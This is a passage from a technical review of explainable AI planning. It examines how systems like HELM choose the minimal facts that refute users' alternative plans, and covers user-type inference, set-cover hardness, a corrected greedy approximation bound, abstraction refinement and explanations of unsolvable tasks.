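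Some evidence suggests that users' questions are an unreliable indication of what they believe. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models translate between users and a planner. In a pilot, lay users often struggled to come up with questions, so the researchers added suggestions that users could click. In the main study, participants with the language-model interface picked 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from these suggestions. Clicking a suggested question shows that the user found it interesting, but it is poor evidence that they had a mistaken plan in mind.

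The 60% and 10% above are invented. To use the probabilistic approach, a real system would need to know how often each kind of user asks each kind of question, and those figures are difficult to obtain.

### Learning user types from labelled behaviour

Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021) get such numbers from data in *Not all users are the same*. Their main example is a robot that rescues a disaster victim while a human supervisor watches. There are five types of supervisor, each with two mistaken beliefs. One type thinks that refuelling wastes time and that puddles may break the robot. The robot can correct each belief with a short message.

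The system must first identify the types. It collects data from earlier observers, who say whether they would find a given step of the robot's behaviour explicable after receiving a given set of messages. For each observer, it works out the smallest set of messages that would make all the steps in their data explicable, then groups observers who need similar messages. To choose the number of groups, it counts how often members of the same group disagree about the same step after the same messages, and stops adding groups when another would barely reduce the disagreement.

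With the types in hand, the system can identify a new user during the interaction. The user labels each step that the robot has shown so far, and the system updates its belief $b(t)$ that the user is of type $t$:

$$b_{\text{new}}(t) \propto b_{\text{old}}(t) \prod_i P(l_i \mid \tau_i, E, t)$$

Here $l_i$ is the user's label for step $\tau_i$, and $E$ is the set of messages so far. The calculation is the same as for the careless engineer, but uses learned probabilities instead of invented ones. The system chooses its messages by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's type.

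A robot using a POMDP may also gain by not explaining a step. If one type of user would find the step odd and another would not, the robot can show it without explanation and see how the user reacts. In simulations, however, a planner that ignored the value of such probing did about as well as one that looked ahead. The planner tended to correct its wrong guesses because the user kept finding things odd.

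Soni and colleagues penalized the simulated system for each message and each step it showed that the user found odd. In the rescue task, with the two weighted equally, the average penalty was 1.73 when the system was given the user's type. The penalty was 0.93 higher when the system had to infer the type and 12.06 higher when it treated all users as a single type.

They then ran a study with 40 people. Half received personalised messages, and the other half received messages chosen to make sense to all five types.

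| Average result | Messages for all types | Personalised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 120.48 seconds | 100.85 seconds |
| Steps still unexplained at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.45 |

All three differences were statistically significant. They suggest that answering for every possible user at once, as HELM also does, has a disadvantage. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to HELM, because its users narrow the answer by raising a foil. The participants here raised none, so the messages had to cover everything that any type of user might find odd. The quiz scores also suggest that it isn't safe to assume users remember the facts explained to them, since even the group with personalised messages did not answer every question correctly.

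The study did not test whether real people fall into a few types. The researchers assigned each participant a type and taught them its beliefs, and they trained the system on simulated observers whom they had already sorted into the correct types. Collecting real data would take a lot of work, since each of the 15 observers in the rescue simulations supplied 300 labelled data points. The approach does drop HELM's requirement that the user's model be an exact simplification of the robot's, which Soni and colleagues point out may not always hold, but it assumes instead that every user belongs to one of a fixed set of types.

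### Learning from dialogue

*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents Persona, a system that does not need user types. Persona keeps a probability for each possible model of the user and updates these probabilities after every argument in a conversation. If the user gives an argument a probability $p$ of being true, Persona sets the total probability of the models consistent with the argument to $p$, and the total for the rest to $1-p$.

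The paper's worked example starts with eight equally likely models, two of which agree with the system's first argument. The user's stated confidence in that argument translates into a probability of 0.67, so each of the two models rises from 0.125 to about 0.335. The user then replies with a counterargument that has a probability of 0.9 and fits two other models. Those two rise to 0.45 each, and the first two drop to about 0.04 each. Strict exclusion would have set the first two to zero, as would Persona if the counterargument's probability were 1.

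Persona needs data on the arguments, the user's confidence in them, and the user's ranking of several possible views. It needs the rankings to fit a personal curve, because one person's "high confidence" may be another's "average". Tang and colleagues analysed data from 184 people who discussed with a chatbot whether a fictional venue suited a company event. Persona predicted participants' rankings better than earlier argument-based methods in nearly every round. However, the personal curve gave no significant advantage over plain Bayesian updating in the fifth round, or in predicting which arguments people believed. Participants chose their counterarguments from a menu, and the researchers left for future work both planning tasks and the translation of ordinary language into logic.

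Language models can do some of that translation. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that uses a language model to interpret questions such as "Why can you not grasp the apple?". The system compares the question with the robot's own records of objects and actions to find a mismatch. The robot may have no record of that kind of object, may not currently detect one, or may not have learned the action, or the action's preconditions may not be met. The system uses only the question, the robot's own models and any objection the user makes to the answer.

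Unlike HELM, the system also has a category for questions that wrongly imply a disagreement. If someone asks why the robot can't pick up an apple that it can pick up, the system replies that the robot can. In tests on prepared examples, its explanations were correct every time for missing objects and 79% of the time for unmet preconditions. The second figure rose to 92% when the researchers added a dictionary for obscure names in the robot's records, such as a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. They have not yet run a study with users. The method also identifies only the mismatch behind one question and doesn't estimate the person's overall expertise.

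Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose that a robot consider what people do as well as what they ask. When a person does something the robot didn't predict, the robot asks why, and a language model works out which facts the person or the robot is missing. After explaining a fact, the robot asks the person to restate it. HELM could borrow this step to check whether the user has understood a restored fluent. The paper describes a planned experiment but has no results.

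COMPASS, presented in *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis et al., 2026), comes closest to explaining plans to users at different levels of expertise, but it has to be told whether the user is an AI expert, an expert in finance or administration, or a non-expert. It uses a POMDP to track the user's attention and understanding, relying on a separate predictor that the researchers assume is available, and it records which explanations users accept or reject. It uses this information to choose how detailed, formal and structured a language model's explanation should be, whereas HELM chooses which facts to include.

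The results from 32 participants were mixed. In a construction task, AI experts raised their ratings 21 times after adaptation and lowered them 10 times, whereas the four finance and management experts raised theirs three times and lowered them seven times. The study also provides little evidence about inferring hidden states, because Vázquez and colleagues adapted the explanations to preferences that participants had stated.

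Fouilhé and colleagues' language models adapt to users by keeping track of the conversation, without estimating a user model. This lets users ask follow-up questions and request shorter or fuller answers. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one reply, so a system that needs many exchanges to identify a user's model may often not get them. The researchers also checked the translations of 100 questions and found 91 correct. Most of the errors led only to an unnecessary request for clarification or a misrouted question. In a system like HELM, however, translating a question into the wrong foil could exclude the user's real model, even if the user had worded the question carefully.

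## Choosing the smallest set of facts that settles the question

Once HELM has the user's foils and the most abstract candidates, it searches for the smallest set of uncertain fluents whose explanation makes every foil fail.

### Explanatory sets and their cost

Sreedharan and colleagues call a set of fluents $E$ explanatory if restoring it makes every foil fail. In symbols, let $\mathcal{M}_H$ be the user's model and $\gamma_E(\mathcal{M}_H)$ the same model after the system restores $E$. Then $E$ is explanatory if

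$$\text{for every } \pi \in F,\quad \pi \text{ does not solve } \gamma_E(\mathcal{M}_H)$$

For the novice's foil, "the battery is above 75%" is an explanatory set by itself. Adding "the store is full" gives another explanatory set, although the added fluent contributes nothing. A set containing only "the solar panels are active" is not explanatory. If the foils fail in the full model, an explanatory set always exists, because restoring every uncertain fluent produces the full model.

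To turn a fluent into a message, the system lists the places where the fluent appears in the full model. For the 75% threshold, the rover tells the novice that the battery starts below it, sampling requires a charge above it, sampling uses up this charge, and a reset at the lander restores the charge. Each statement changes one detail of the user's model, and the size of an explanation is the number of such changes. Explaining the threshold takes four changes in this simple version, and more if the rover can also sample soil.

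The charge requirement alone makes the novice's foil fail. But a novice who heard only about that requirement would think the rover's own plan fails too, so the rover also has to mention the reset.

Each change concerns a single fluent, so the cost of a set is the sum of its members' costs. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a user's mental load and familiarity with a concept also affect how hard an explanation is to understand, but they leave both out of the basic measure to keep it simple.

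### Checking one fluent at a time

The count of candidate models in the previous section relied on each fluent acting independently of the others. This independence also lets us find the smallest explanation without knowing the user's model, so it is worth proving.

Take a fixed plan $\pi = \langle a_1, \ldots, a_n \rangle$ and a fluent $p$. Let $v_i(p)$ be 1 if $p$ is true after step $i$ and 0 if it is false, with $v_0(p)$ as its starting value. By the rule for applying actions,

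$$v_i(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i \text{ deletes } p \\ 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ adds } p \text{ and does not delete it} \\ v_{i-1}(p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No other fluent appears in this rule, so a program can test whether $p$ breaks the plan while ignoring the others. The plan works in a model exactly when none of the model's fluents breaks it.

Write $B(\pi)$ for the uncertain fluents that break foil $\pi$. The resolution set of a fluent $p$ contains the foils that fail once the system restores it:

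$$\mathcal{R}_F(p) = \{\pi \in F : p \in B(\pi)\}$$

Sreedharan and colleagues define resolution sets relative to a set of models, but the same sets qualify whichever candidate model is used. If $p$ makes one of the user's foils fail, no candidate can already include $p$, and restoring it makes that foil fail in all of them.

Suppose one user raises both the novice's foil and the engineer's. The resolution set of the battery threshold contains the novice's foil, that of the panel fluent contains the engineer's, and that of the store fluent is empty. Restoring the threshold and the panels together refutes both foils. In general, a set of fluents refutes exactly the foils that its members refute individually:

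$$\mathcal{R}_F(\{p_1, p_2\}) = \mathcal{R}_F(p_1) \cup \mathcal{R}_F(p_2)$$

This would not be true if actions had conditional effects, which happen only in some circumstances. Suppose the rover can always run the charging action, but charging raises the battery above 75% only if the panels are clean, and they are dirty. The user's foil is to drive to the rock, charge and sample. If the system restores only the battery threshold, the user still thinks that charging always works. If it restores only "the panels are clean", the user does not know that sampling needs a charge. The system must restore both fluents to refute the foil.

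The 2018 version of HELM has a similar problem even without explicit conditional effects, because it lets a plan continue past an action that cannot run. Whether an action adds a fluent then depends on other fluents. If the 2018 rule is applied to the engineer's foil from the 2021 example, restoring the panel fluent alone makes the charging step do nothing, but the rover can still sample because the user's model contains no charge requirement. Restoring the threshold alone leaves a model in which charging can still succeed, so the engineer would have to be told about both. Sreedharan and colleagues also stated the union rule in 2018, but this foil is a counterexample. Under the 2021 rule, the plan stops at the failed charging step, so restoring the panel fluent is enough.

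### Why the system need not know the user's model

Let $P_H$ be the uncertain fluents that the user already knows. Users raise foils that they believe would work, so none of the fluents in $P_H$ breaks any of their foils. After the explanation, the user knows $P_H \cup E$. A foil $\pi$ now fails exactly when this larger set contains a fluent that breaks it, and

$$(P_H \cup E) \cap B(\pi) = \underbrace{(P_H \cap B(\pi))}_{\text{empty}} \cup (E \cap B(\pi)) = E \cap B(\pi)$$

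A set $E$ is explanatory if it contains at least one member of $B(\pi)$ for each foil, regardless of who raised the foils or what they know. The person who asked and the least informed person who could have asked therefore have the same explanatory sets, and the same minimum-cost sets.

This is HELM's central result (Proposition 6 in the 2021 paper). Sreedharan and colleagues summarise it as "uncertainty over human models results in no loss of optimality". They prove it by showing that a set is explanatory for the user if and only if it is explanatory for the most abstract candidates.

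Their statement requires every most abstract candidate to be a simplification of the user's model, which can fail in a lattice with several top models. In the cube without its top, the novice's foil leaves two most abstract candidates, one without the threshold and the store and one without the threshold and the panels. A user whose model is the first candidate knows about the panels but not the store. The second candidate includes the store, so it is not a simplification of that user's model. The argument above does not need the condition, and the smallest explanation for everyone is still the threshold.

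The result is surprising because an explanation designed to suit many possible users would normally include something for each of them, and so more than any one user needs. Sreedharan and colleagues contrast the result with their earlier work on explaining to a set of arbitrary user models, where an explanation that suits every model may not be the smallest for the real one. In HELM, each foil guarantees that the user lacks every fluent that could refute it, so the smallest explanation contains nothing the user already knows. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that, in practice, a system can assume the user knows less than they do and still produce the right explanation.

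The proof assumes that foils are sincere, so it does not cover the tired engineer who carelessly asks the novice's question. It also assumes that foils are complete and fail outright, and the result may not hold for foils that are only partly specified or that work but cost too much.

### The same question gets the same answer

If explanatory sets depend only on the foils and the system's model, two people who ask the same question get the same answer whatever their expertise, provided the system breaks ties the same way each time. Sreedharan and colleagues do not spell out this consequence.

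This fits poorly with the sandstorm example that opens the 2021 paper, where the mission controller would probably prefer to hear about the sample rule and the engineer about the motors. If both propose the same foil, HELM selects the fluent with the lower cost and explains it to both of them. Estimating their models from the foil cannot help, because neither person can have known about the sample rule or the recalibration when they proposed it.

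HELM can still give different explanations when people ask different questions, as the novice and the engineer do in the rock-sampling example. A designer can also change the costs of the fluents, or build an ordered lattice that adds penalties for difficult concepts. But the designer makes these choices before anyone asks a question, and they apply to every user. The basic method is therefore less personalized than the word "Personalized" in the 2021 paper's title suggests.

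The missing personalisation matters only when several facts could refute the same foil. If only one fluent refutes it, every user needs to hear about that fluent. If several do, a system with a good guess about the user's expertise could assign each fluent one cost for novices and another for engineers. The rover could use the probabilistic methods in the previous section to choose which set of costs to apply.

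### One foil is easy and many are hard

For a single foil, the lowest-cost explanation is always the one fluent in $B(\pi)$ with the lowest cost, since adding another would only raise the total. With several foils, a user needs at most one fluent per foil, but some fluents may refute several foils, so the system has to find the combination with the lowest total cost.

This is the weighted set cover problem. Given a collection of items and several weighted subsets of them, the aim is to choose subsets that together include every item and have the lowest total weight. In HELM, the items are the foils, and each fluent corresponds to the subset of foils it refutes.

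Sreedharan and colleagues show that HELM's problem inherits the general difficulty of set cover. They prove that deciding whether an explanatory set of a given size exists is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed set quickly by restoring its fluents and running the foils, but no known method finds such a set quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Their proof sketch turns any set cover problem into an explanation problem, with a foil for each item and a fluent for each subset. They do not write out the planning model, but it is easy to build one:

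1. Create a fluent for each subset. All of these fluents start false, and no action makes them true.
2. For each item, create an action that achieves the goal. Its preconditions are the fluents for all the subsets that contain the item.
3. Let each foil consist of one of these actions by itself.
4. Add one more action that achieves the goal and has no preconditions, so that the system has a valid plan.

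If the user's model lacks all the fluents, every foil seems to work. Restoring a fluent refutes exactly the foils for the items in its subset, so a method that always found the smallest explanation quickly would also solve set cover quickly.

The difficulty comes from the number of foils, though, and people probably won't raise many at a time. Four foils have only 16 possible combinations of "refuted" and "not refuted". A program could go through the fluents one by one and record the smallest set found so far that produces each combination. With 12 uncertain predicates, that takes at most 192 steps. The program would also need the resolution sets, but it could find them by running through each foil once, tracking every uncertain fluent and continuing past any failures. So for a handful of foils, a program should be able to find the smallest explanation quickly.

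Sreedharan and colleagues use more general search methods, including A*, a standard algorithm that builds up possible answers piece by piece and extends the most promising one first. Each partial answer is a set of fluents to restore, together with the most abstract candidates after restoring them. The search stops when all the foils fail in those candidates. In its "blind" form, A* considers only the cost so far, and the first answer it finds has the lowest possible cost.

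Another version also estimates the remaining cost. For speed, it counts a fluent as refuting every foil in which some action has that fluent as a precondition, whether or not the precondition is met. It then chooses fluents greedily based on these rough resolution sets. The estimate can be too high, so this version may miss the lowest-cost explanation.

### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

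The greedy algorithm can also produce explanations directly. It first works out which foils each fluent refutes. Then it repeatedly chooses the fluent with the lowest cost per newly refuted foil,

$$p_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_p \frac{C_p}{|F' \cap \mathcal{R}_F(p)|}$$

where $F'$ contains the foils that are still standing. It stops when $F'$ is empty.

Here is a small case in which it misses the best answer. A user has raised four foils, and three fluents are available.

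| Fluent | Cost | Foils it refutes | Cost per new foil, first round | Cost per new foil, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.50 | Refutes nothing new |
| B | 3 | 3 and 4 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| C | 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.33 | Already chosen |

The algorithm takes C first because it looks like the best value. That leaves only foil 4, which only B refutes, so the algorithm adds B for a total cost of 7. A and B together would refute all the foils at a cost of 6.

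This example violates the guarantee that Sreedharan and colleagues give for the greedy algorithm. In both 2018 and 2021, they state that the cost of its explanation is at most $\ln k$ times the minimum cost, where $k$ is the largest number of foils that any single fluent refutes. Here $k = 3$ and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so the cost should be at most 6.59. The formula also fails when there is only one foil, because then $k = 1$ and $\ln 1 = 0$, and every greedy explanation would need a cost of zero.

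The correct factor is the harmonic number

$$H(k) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{k}$$

According to *New Greedy Heuristics For Set Cover and Set Packing* (2013), Vašek Chvátal proved this bound for weighted set cover. *Verified Approximation Algorithms* (2021) contains a proof checked with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical arguments. In the example, $H(3) \approx 1.83$, which gives a limit of 11, and the greedy cost of 7 is well below it. $H(k)$ is roughly $\ln k + 0.58$ for large $k$, so the printed formula is nearly right when one fluent refutes a great many foils, but badly wrong for the few foils a person is likely to raise.

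The proof divides the cost of each fluent the algorithm chooses equally among the foils that it newly refutes. Take any fluent $p$ in the cheapest explanation, and suppose that it refutes $d$ foils. While $j$ of those foils are still standing, the algorithm could choose $p$ and pay $C_p/j$ for each of them. It always takes the lowest price per foil, so it pays no more than $C_p/j$ for the next one it refutes. For all $d$ foils together, it pays at most

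$$\frac{C_p}{d} + \frac{C_p}{d-1} + \cdots + \frac{C_p}{1} = C_p \, H(d)$$

Together, the fluents in the lowest-cost explanation refute every foil, so adding up these limits shows that the greedy explanation's cost is at most $H(k)$ times the lowest cost. In the example, B refutes foils 3 and 4. The algorithm assigns a cost of 1.33 to foil 3, as its share of C's cost, and 3 to foil 4. The total of 4.33 is just under the limit of $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$.

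No better bound in terms of $k$ is possible for this algorithm, since *New Greedy Heuristics For Set Cover and Set Packing* also describes cases that come arbitrarily close to $H(k)$. For an example with four foils, suppose that one broad fluent refutes all of them at a cost of 13, and that four narrow fluents refute one each at costs of 3, 4, 6 and 12. The broad fluent initially costs 3.25 per foil, so the algorithm picks the narrow one that costs 3. The broad fluent then costs 4.33 per remaining foil, so the algorithm picks the narrow one that costs 4. It continues until it has chosen all four narrow fluents at a total cost of 25, and the user hears four facts when the broad fluent alone would have been enough.

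### Results on standard planning problems

Sreedharan and colleagues compared blind A*, A* with the estimate, and the greedy algorithm on five domains from the International Planning Competition, with 30 problems in each. Besides the rover and Sokoban, the domains cover mixing drinks (Barman), pointing satellites, and woodworking. To simulate a user, they picked random models from each problem's lattice, made plans in them, and used the plans that failed in the full model as foils. The averages for four foils were as follows.

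| Domain | Cost of explaining every uncertain predicate | Cheapest explanation | Greedy explanation | Time for cheapest (blind A*) | Time for greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 90.70 | 17.19 | 18.45 | 24.99 s | 10.34 s |
| Rover | 192.83 | 10.87 | 11.42 | 203.83 s | 49.32 s |
| Satellite | 62.73 | 43.27 | 43.88 | 18.67 s | 5.85 s |
| Woodworking | 154.00 | 28.62 | 30.41 | 24.70 s | 12.13 s |
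| Sokoban | 220.69 | 136.41 | 141.93 | 8.75 s | 5.23 s |

Greedy explanations were close to the best possible, with costs 1% to 7% above the lowest. With two foils, the worst result was 11% above, in Barman. The unlucky cases from the theory seem to be rare in these problems. A* with the estimate was always within 0.01 of the lowest average cost, although this isn't guaranteed. But it saved much less time, taking 181.87 seconds for the rover with four foils.

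With a single foil, every explanation contained exactly one predicate, as the theory requires. The greedy algorithm was often the slowest in these cases, taking 19.18 seconds for the rover compared with 7.86 seconds for blind A*, because it computes all the resolution sets before choosing anything. Sreedharan and colleagues explain that this step is slow for long plans and is worth the time only when the explanation involves several predicates.

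Even the greedy method's time of 49 seconds is a long wait in a conversation. The problem's theoretical hardness doesn't seem to explain the delay, because choosing among 12 predicates to refute four foils is a tiny set cover problem. Most of the time presumably went into building models and running foils in them. Tracking each fluent through a foil only once might avoid much of this work, but the researchers did not test this.

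How much an explanation leaves out varies a lot between domains. For the rover, the lowest-cost explanation conveys about 6% of the changes in a full account. For the simulated user who thinks the rover can transmit soil data without a sample, restoring the soil-analysis predicate has a cost of 2, whereas explaining every uncertain predicate would have a cost of 55. In the standard rover domain, this predicate appears in two action definitions, so the message can simply be that sampling soil gives the rover an analysis and transmitting soil data requires one.

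The reduction is much smaller in Sokoban, where the explanation with the fewest changes still conveys 62% of all changes. One reason is that the lattices there have only three predicates, and refuting four foils takes an average of 2.22 of them. But refuting even a single foil takes 51.21 changes on average, although the explanation contains only one predicate. Many of these changes are probably individual facts about the layout of the puzzle. A person would hardly see a list of 51 statements as one fact, and would probably want a summary or a picture.

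These experiments measure explanation cost and speed, not whether HELM models its users accurately. Because the foils came from models in the lattice, the simulated users always fitted HELM's assumptions: they had no false beliefs, they lacked only predicates that the designer had listed, and they proposed only plans that worked in their own models. Real people may also choose different foils from a planner working in a randomly simplified model. A single fluent may settle several foils that share one misunderstanding, but foils about unrelated parts of the plan will require a longer explanation.

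### Refining models in hardware and software verification

HELM's use of failed plans to decide which details to restore resembles an established technique in model checking, the field that develops automatic ways to test whether a design can ever misbehave. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, described a way to check designs that are too large to examine in full detail. The program works as follows:

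1. It builds a simplified model that allows everything the real design can do, and possibly more.
2. It looks for a counterexample, a run of the simplified model that violates the required property. If there is none, the real design is safe too.
3. If there is a counterexample, the program checks whether the real design could behave that way. If so, it has found a bug.
4. If not, the counterexample is spurious. The program adds enough detail to the model to rule it out, and returns to step 2.

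One of their examples is a traffic light that changes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose a program must prove that the light always returns to red, but the simplified model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". In this model the light can stay on "go" forever, because the change from green to yellow becomes a change from "go" to "go". Separating the two colours again removes the problem.

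A user's foil is like this endless "go" because it works in a simplified model and fails in the real one. Restoring a fluent corresponds to separating green from yellow. Clarke and colleagues also applied the method to a Fujitsu multimedia processor whose description ran to about 10,000 lines, and which two leading model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, their program found a previously unknown bug.

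Planning researchers have adapted the technique in several ways. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) describes a planner that starts with a model containing no fluents. Whenever a plan works in the simplified model but fails in the full one, the planner adds all the variables that appear in a proof of the failure. Seipp and Helmert (2013), in *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement*, used finer refinements to estimate a state's distance from the goal, and their program made tens of thousands of these refinements in a few minutes. The algorithm most similar to HELM's lattice search is probably the one Rovner, Sievers and Helmert present in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Pattern Selection in Optimal Classical Planning*, which uses failed plans to choose which variables a projection should keep.

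Sreedharan and colleagues regard HELM as a variant of this family, but emphasise that a verification program has access to the simplified model that produced the counterexample, whereas HELM does not have access to the user's model. This difference matters less than one would expect because the smallest explanation is the same for every candidate user model.

A more important difference is that a verification program can add thousands of details if they help, since no human has to learn them. In 2018, Sreedharan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, such methods assign no costs to refinements and so could not find the lowest-cost explanation for a set of foils. Clarke and colleagues did want the smallest refinement, because it gives the smallest model to check, but they proved that finding it is NP-hard and used a fast approximation instead. In their setting, even finding the smallest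 refinement that removes one counterexample can be hard, because there are many ways to divide a merged state. HELM avoids this difficulty by restoring whole fluents, each of which either refutes a given foil or does not.

A verification program also keeps looking for new counterexamples until it finds a real bug or proves that the design is safe, whereas HELM stops as soon as the user's current foils fail and relies on the user to think of the next foil.

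## Answering partial questions, impossible goals and costlier alternatives

People who question a plan rarely write out a complete alternative. They might ask why a rover didn't sample a particular rock, or why it can't do the job at all. The first question covers the many plans that include sampling that rock, and the second covers any plan that reaches the goal. To justify a refusal, the system has to show that all the plans covered by the question fail.

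*Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) extended the lattice of user models to such questions. In its opening example, a woman asks an automated taxi service to pick up her and three friends, and the service replies that one taxi can't do it. Any plan for carrying four people must at some point have three in the taxi, but new city rules allow only two. Telling her this is much quicker than going through every order in which the taxi could collect them.

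### Building the question into the model

The IJCAI 2019 version of *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, by Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, uses the example of a rover that must collect a rock sample and a soil sample and then return to its starting point. It can move only between marked waypoints, and it cannot cross the rough ground around the rock at waypoint P4. The rover reports that the task is impossible. A mission controller with a less detailed map asks why it doesn't collect the rock from P4 and the soil from P7.

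This question is a partial foil because it specifies two actions but not their order, the route or anything else. Any plan that includes both actions fits the question. Other partial foils also specify an order, such as clearing one room before moving to the next.

The system handles a partial foil by adding fluents to the planning model that track how much of the foil the plan has completed. If the controller had asked for the rock first and then the soil, these fluents would record whether the plan has completed none of the request, the rock only, or the rock and then the soil. Collecting the rock moves the plan to the second stage, collecting the soil after that moves it to the third, and the goal now requires the third stage. Sreedharan and colleagues show that a finite-state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them, can represent any such constraint if plans have a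 maximum length.

Let $Q$ contain every action sequence that fits the question, and let $\Pi_{\mathcal{M}}$ contain every plan that works in model $\mathcal{M}$. The plans that work in the new model are the ones in both sets, $\Pi_{\mathcal{M}} \cap Q$. If $\mathcal{M}'$ is a projection of $\mathcal{M}$, every plan in $\Pi_{\mathcal{M}}$ is also in $\Pi_{\mathcal{M}'}$, and therefore

$$\Pi_{\mathcal{M}} \cap Q \subseteq \Pi_{\mathcal{M}'} \cap Q$$

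So deleting fluents still never rules out a valid plan, and the system can use the lattice as before, as long as it doesn't delete the bookkeeping fluents. A complete foil is the special case where $Q$ contains a single plan. When the user asks "why can't you do it at all?", $Q$ contains every sequence.

### Finding a level at which no plan remains

A user who asks why the rover doesn't do X presumably thinks that some plan including X would work. The system therefore keeps the top models in the lattice in which the constrained task has a solution. It then searches for a minimum-cost set of fluents that, when restored, makes the task unsolvable in all of them. As before, the explanation also works for better-informed users.

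In the rover example, the controller might not know which paths the rover can cross, whether it has the equipment for rock or for soil, or whether it has a store. The search finds that explaining the paths is enough. The system tells the controller that the rover can move only along paths it can cross, and that it can't cross some of the paths on the map.

The search is much harder than for complete foils because the system has to work out whether any plan exists for each set of fluents it tries. Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on five problems from each of eight domains, including three from a 2016 competition on unsolvable problems. It explained every problem within their limit of 100 minutes, but the average time ranged from 8 seconds in Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks, to 34 minutes in a rover domain with too little energy for the task. A larger lattice usually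 made the search slower, but sometimes made it faster because the extra models at the top were simpler and the planner could check them quickly.

In six of the domains, the explanation contained between 14% and 48% of the changes needed to describe the full model. In the other two, it contained 92% and 96%. One of these two was a purchasing problem in which the average explanation contained 843 changes, too many for a user to read.

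### Naming the first subgoal out of reach

A user who has the right facts may still not see why every plan fails. With a complete foil, the system can point to the step that fails. Here the plans might fail at many different steps, so Sreedharan and colleagues look for something the plans have in common.

A landmark is a condition that every valid plan must make true at some point. Planners already use landmarks as subgoals, and standard programs can extract them. But the system can't usefully extract them at the level where it found no plans, because every condition trivially counts as a landmark when there are no plans. So it moves one level up the lattice, to a model that still has plans, and takes the landmarks from that model. They remain necessary in the more detailed model, because any plan that worked in the detailed model would also work in the simpler one.

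The system then goes through the landmarks in order and reports the first one that the rover can't reach in the detailed model. In the model one level up, the rover can cross any ground, and every plan that fits the controller's question takes it to P4. Once the system restores the facts about rough ground, the rover can't get there. The full answer includes both the missing facts and this subgoal. The rover can't cross some of the paths, so it can't reach P4, where it would have to be to collect the rock.

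The test uses more bookkeeping fluents to record which landmarks the rover has already reached, and requires it to reach them in the right order. Testing each landmark by itself would miss some failures. Suppose the rover has enough charge for only one sample, and the user asks it to take rock and then soil. It can take either sample, but it can't take the soil after the rock. If every landmark passes, the system reports the final goal as unreachable.

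In one of the low-energy rover problems, the goal had eight parts, each requiring the rover to send back a sample or an image. The system found that the user needed to know about the rover's energy and how much each action used, and it identified two of the eight parts as impossible to achieve. This is more useful than "there isn't enough energy", because the user can see which requests to drop.

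Fouilhé and colleagues answer the question "Why is the task unsolvable?" with the smallest sets of goals that conflict. If the user then asks how to make the task solvable, their system lists the smallest sets of goals to give up. This works well when the user has asked for too much. It would not help the mission controller understand why the rover can't fetch the rock. That goal is impossible by itself, so it is already a smallest conflicting set, and the answer would only repeat that the rover can't achieve it.

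Users may want a plan as well as a reason. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning assistant for experts who are responsible for the final plan. The user specifies some actions and perhaps their order. If these can be part of a working plan, the assistant suggests one. If not, according to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, it explains why, then looks for a plan that keeps some of the requested actions in the requested order. Unlike HELM, the assistant treats the foil as a sign of what the user prefers.

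### Waypoints for a draining battery

The models so far contain only facts that are true or false, but a real battery drains continuously, and at different rates on different ground. Hybrid systems combine discrete steps with quantities that change continuously. Sarwar and Ray (2025) apply an idea very similar to landmarks to these systems in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*.

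In the example, a rover moves on a grid of 25 cells. It starts in cell 11 and has to collect soil in cell 1 and rock in cell 14 before reaching its base in cell 25. The program first ignores the battery and lists every path up to a chosen length. It then finds the longest sequence of cells that all of these paths visit in the same order, which here is 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14. Finally, it takes the battery into account and checks these cells one by one. Cell 13 is the first that the rover can't reach.

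The rover starts with 10 units of charge. It uses one unit per unit of time on flat ground, two where it takes samples, and three on slopes. If it spends one unit of time in each cell, it uses $1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 11$ units in the six cells before cell 13, one more than it started with. The program's explanation consists only of the cell, so Sarwar and Ray leave this diagnosis to an engineer.

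The program took between 0.03 and 25 seconds on the test problems. However, the number of paths grows very quickly as the maximum length increases. For the rover, raising the maximum from 12 to 20 increased the number of paths from three to 34,361. In two of the six domains, all paths shared only the start and the goal, so the program could report only that the goal was out of reach.

This work extends the landmark step, but not the lattice, to continuous change. It has no model of the user, so it gives every user the same waypoint and doesn't tell them which facts they were missing. Sarwar (2026), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, also describes a version of model reconciliation for unsolvable hybrid problems, which compares the system's model with a human's. Neither work combines continuous change with uncertainty about what the user knows.

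### The price of not knowing the user

For complete foils, the minimum-cost explanation is the same whatever the user knows. Sreedharan and colleagues do not discuss whether this holds for partial questions, but a small example worked out from their definitions shows that it does not.

A truck has to cross a river by a bridge, which is closed, or a tunnel, which is blocked, and no action can open either. The user asks why the truck can't get across. The fluents "the bridge is open" and "the tunnel is clear" are uncertain.

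| What the user already knows | Routes that seem to work | What the user needs to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | Bridge and tunnel | Both facts |
| The bridge is closed | Tunnel | The tunnel is blocked |
| The tunnel is blocked | Bridge | The bridge is closed |
| Both facts | None | Nothing, and would not have asked |

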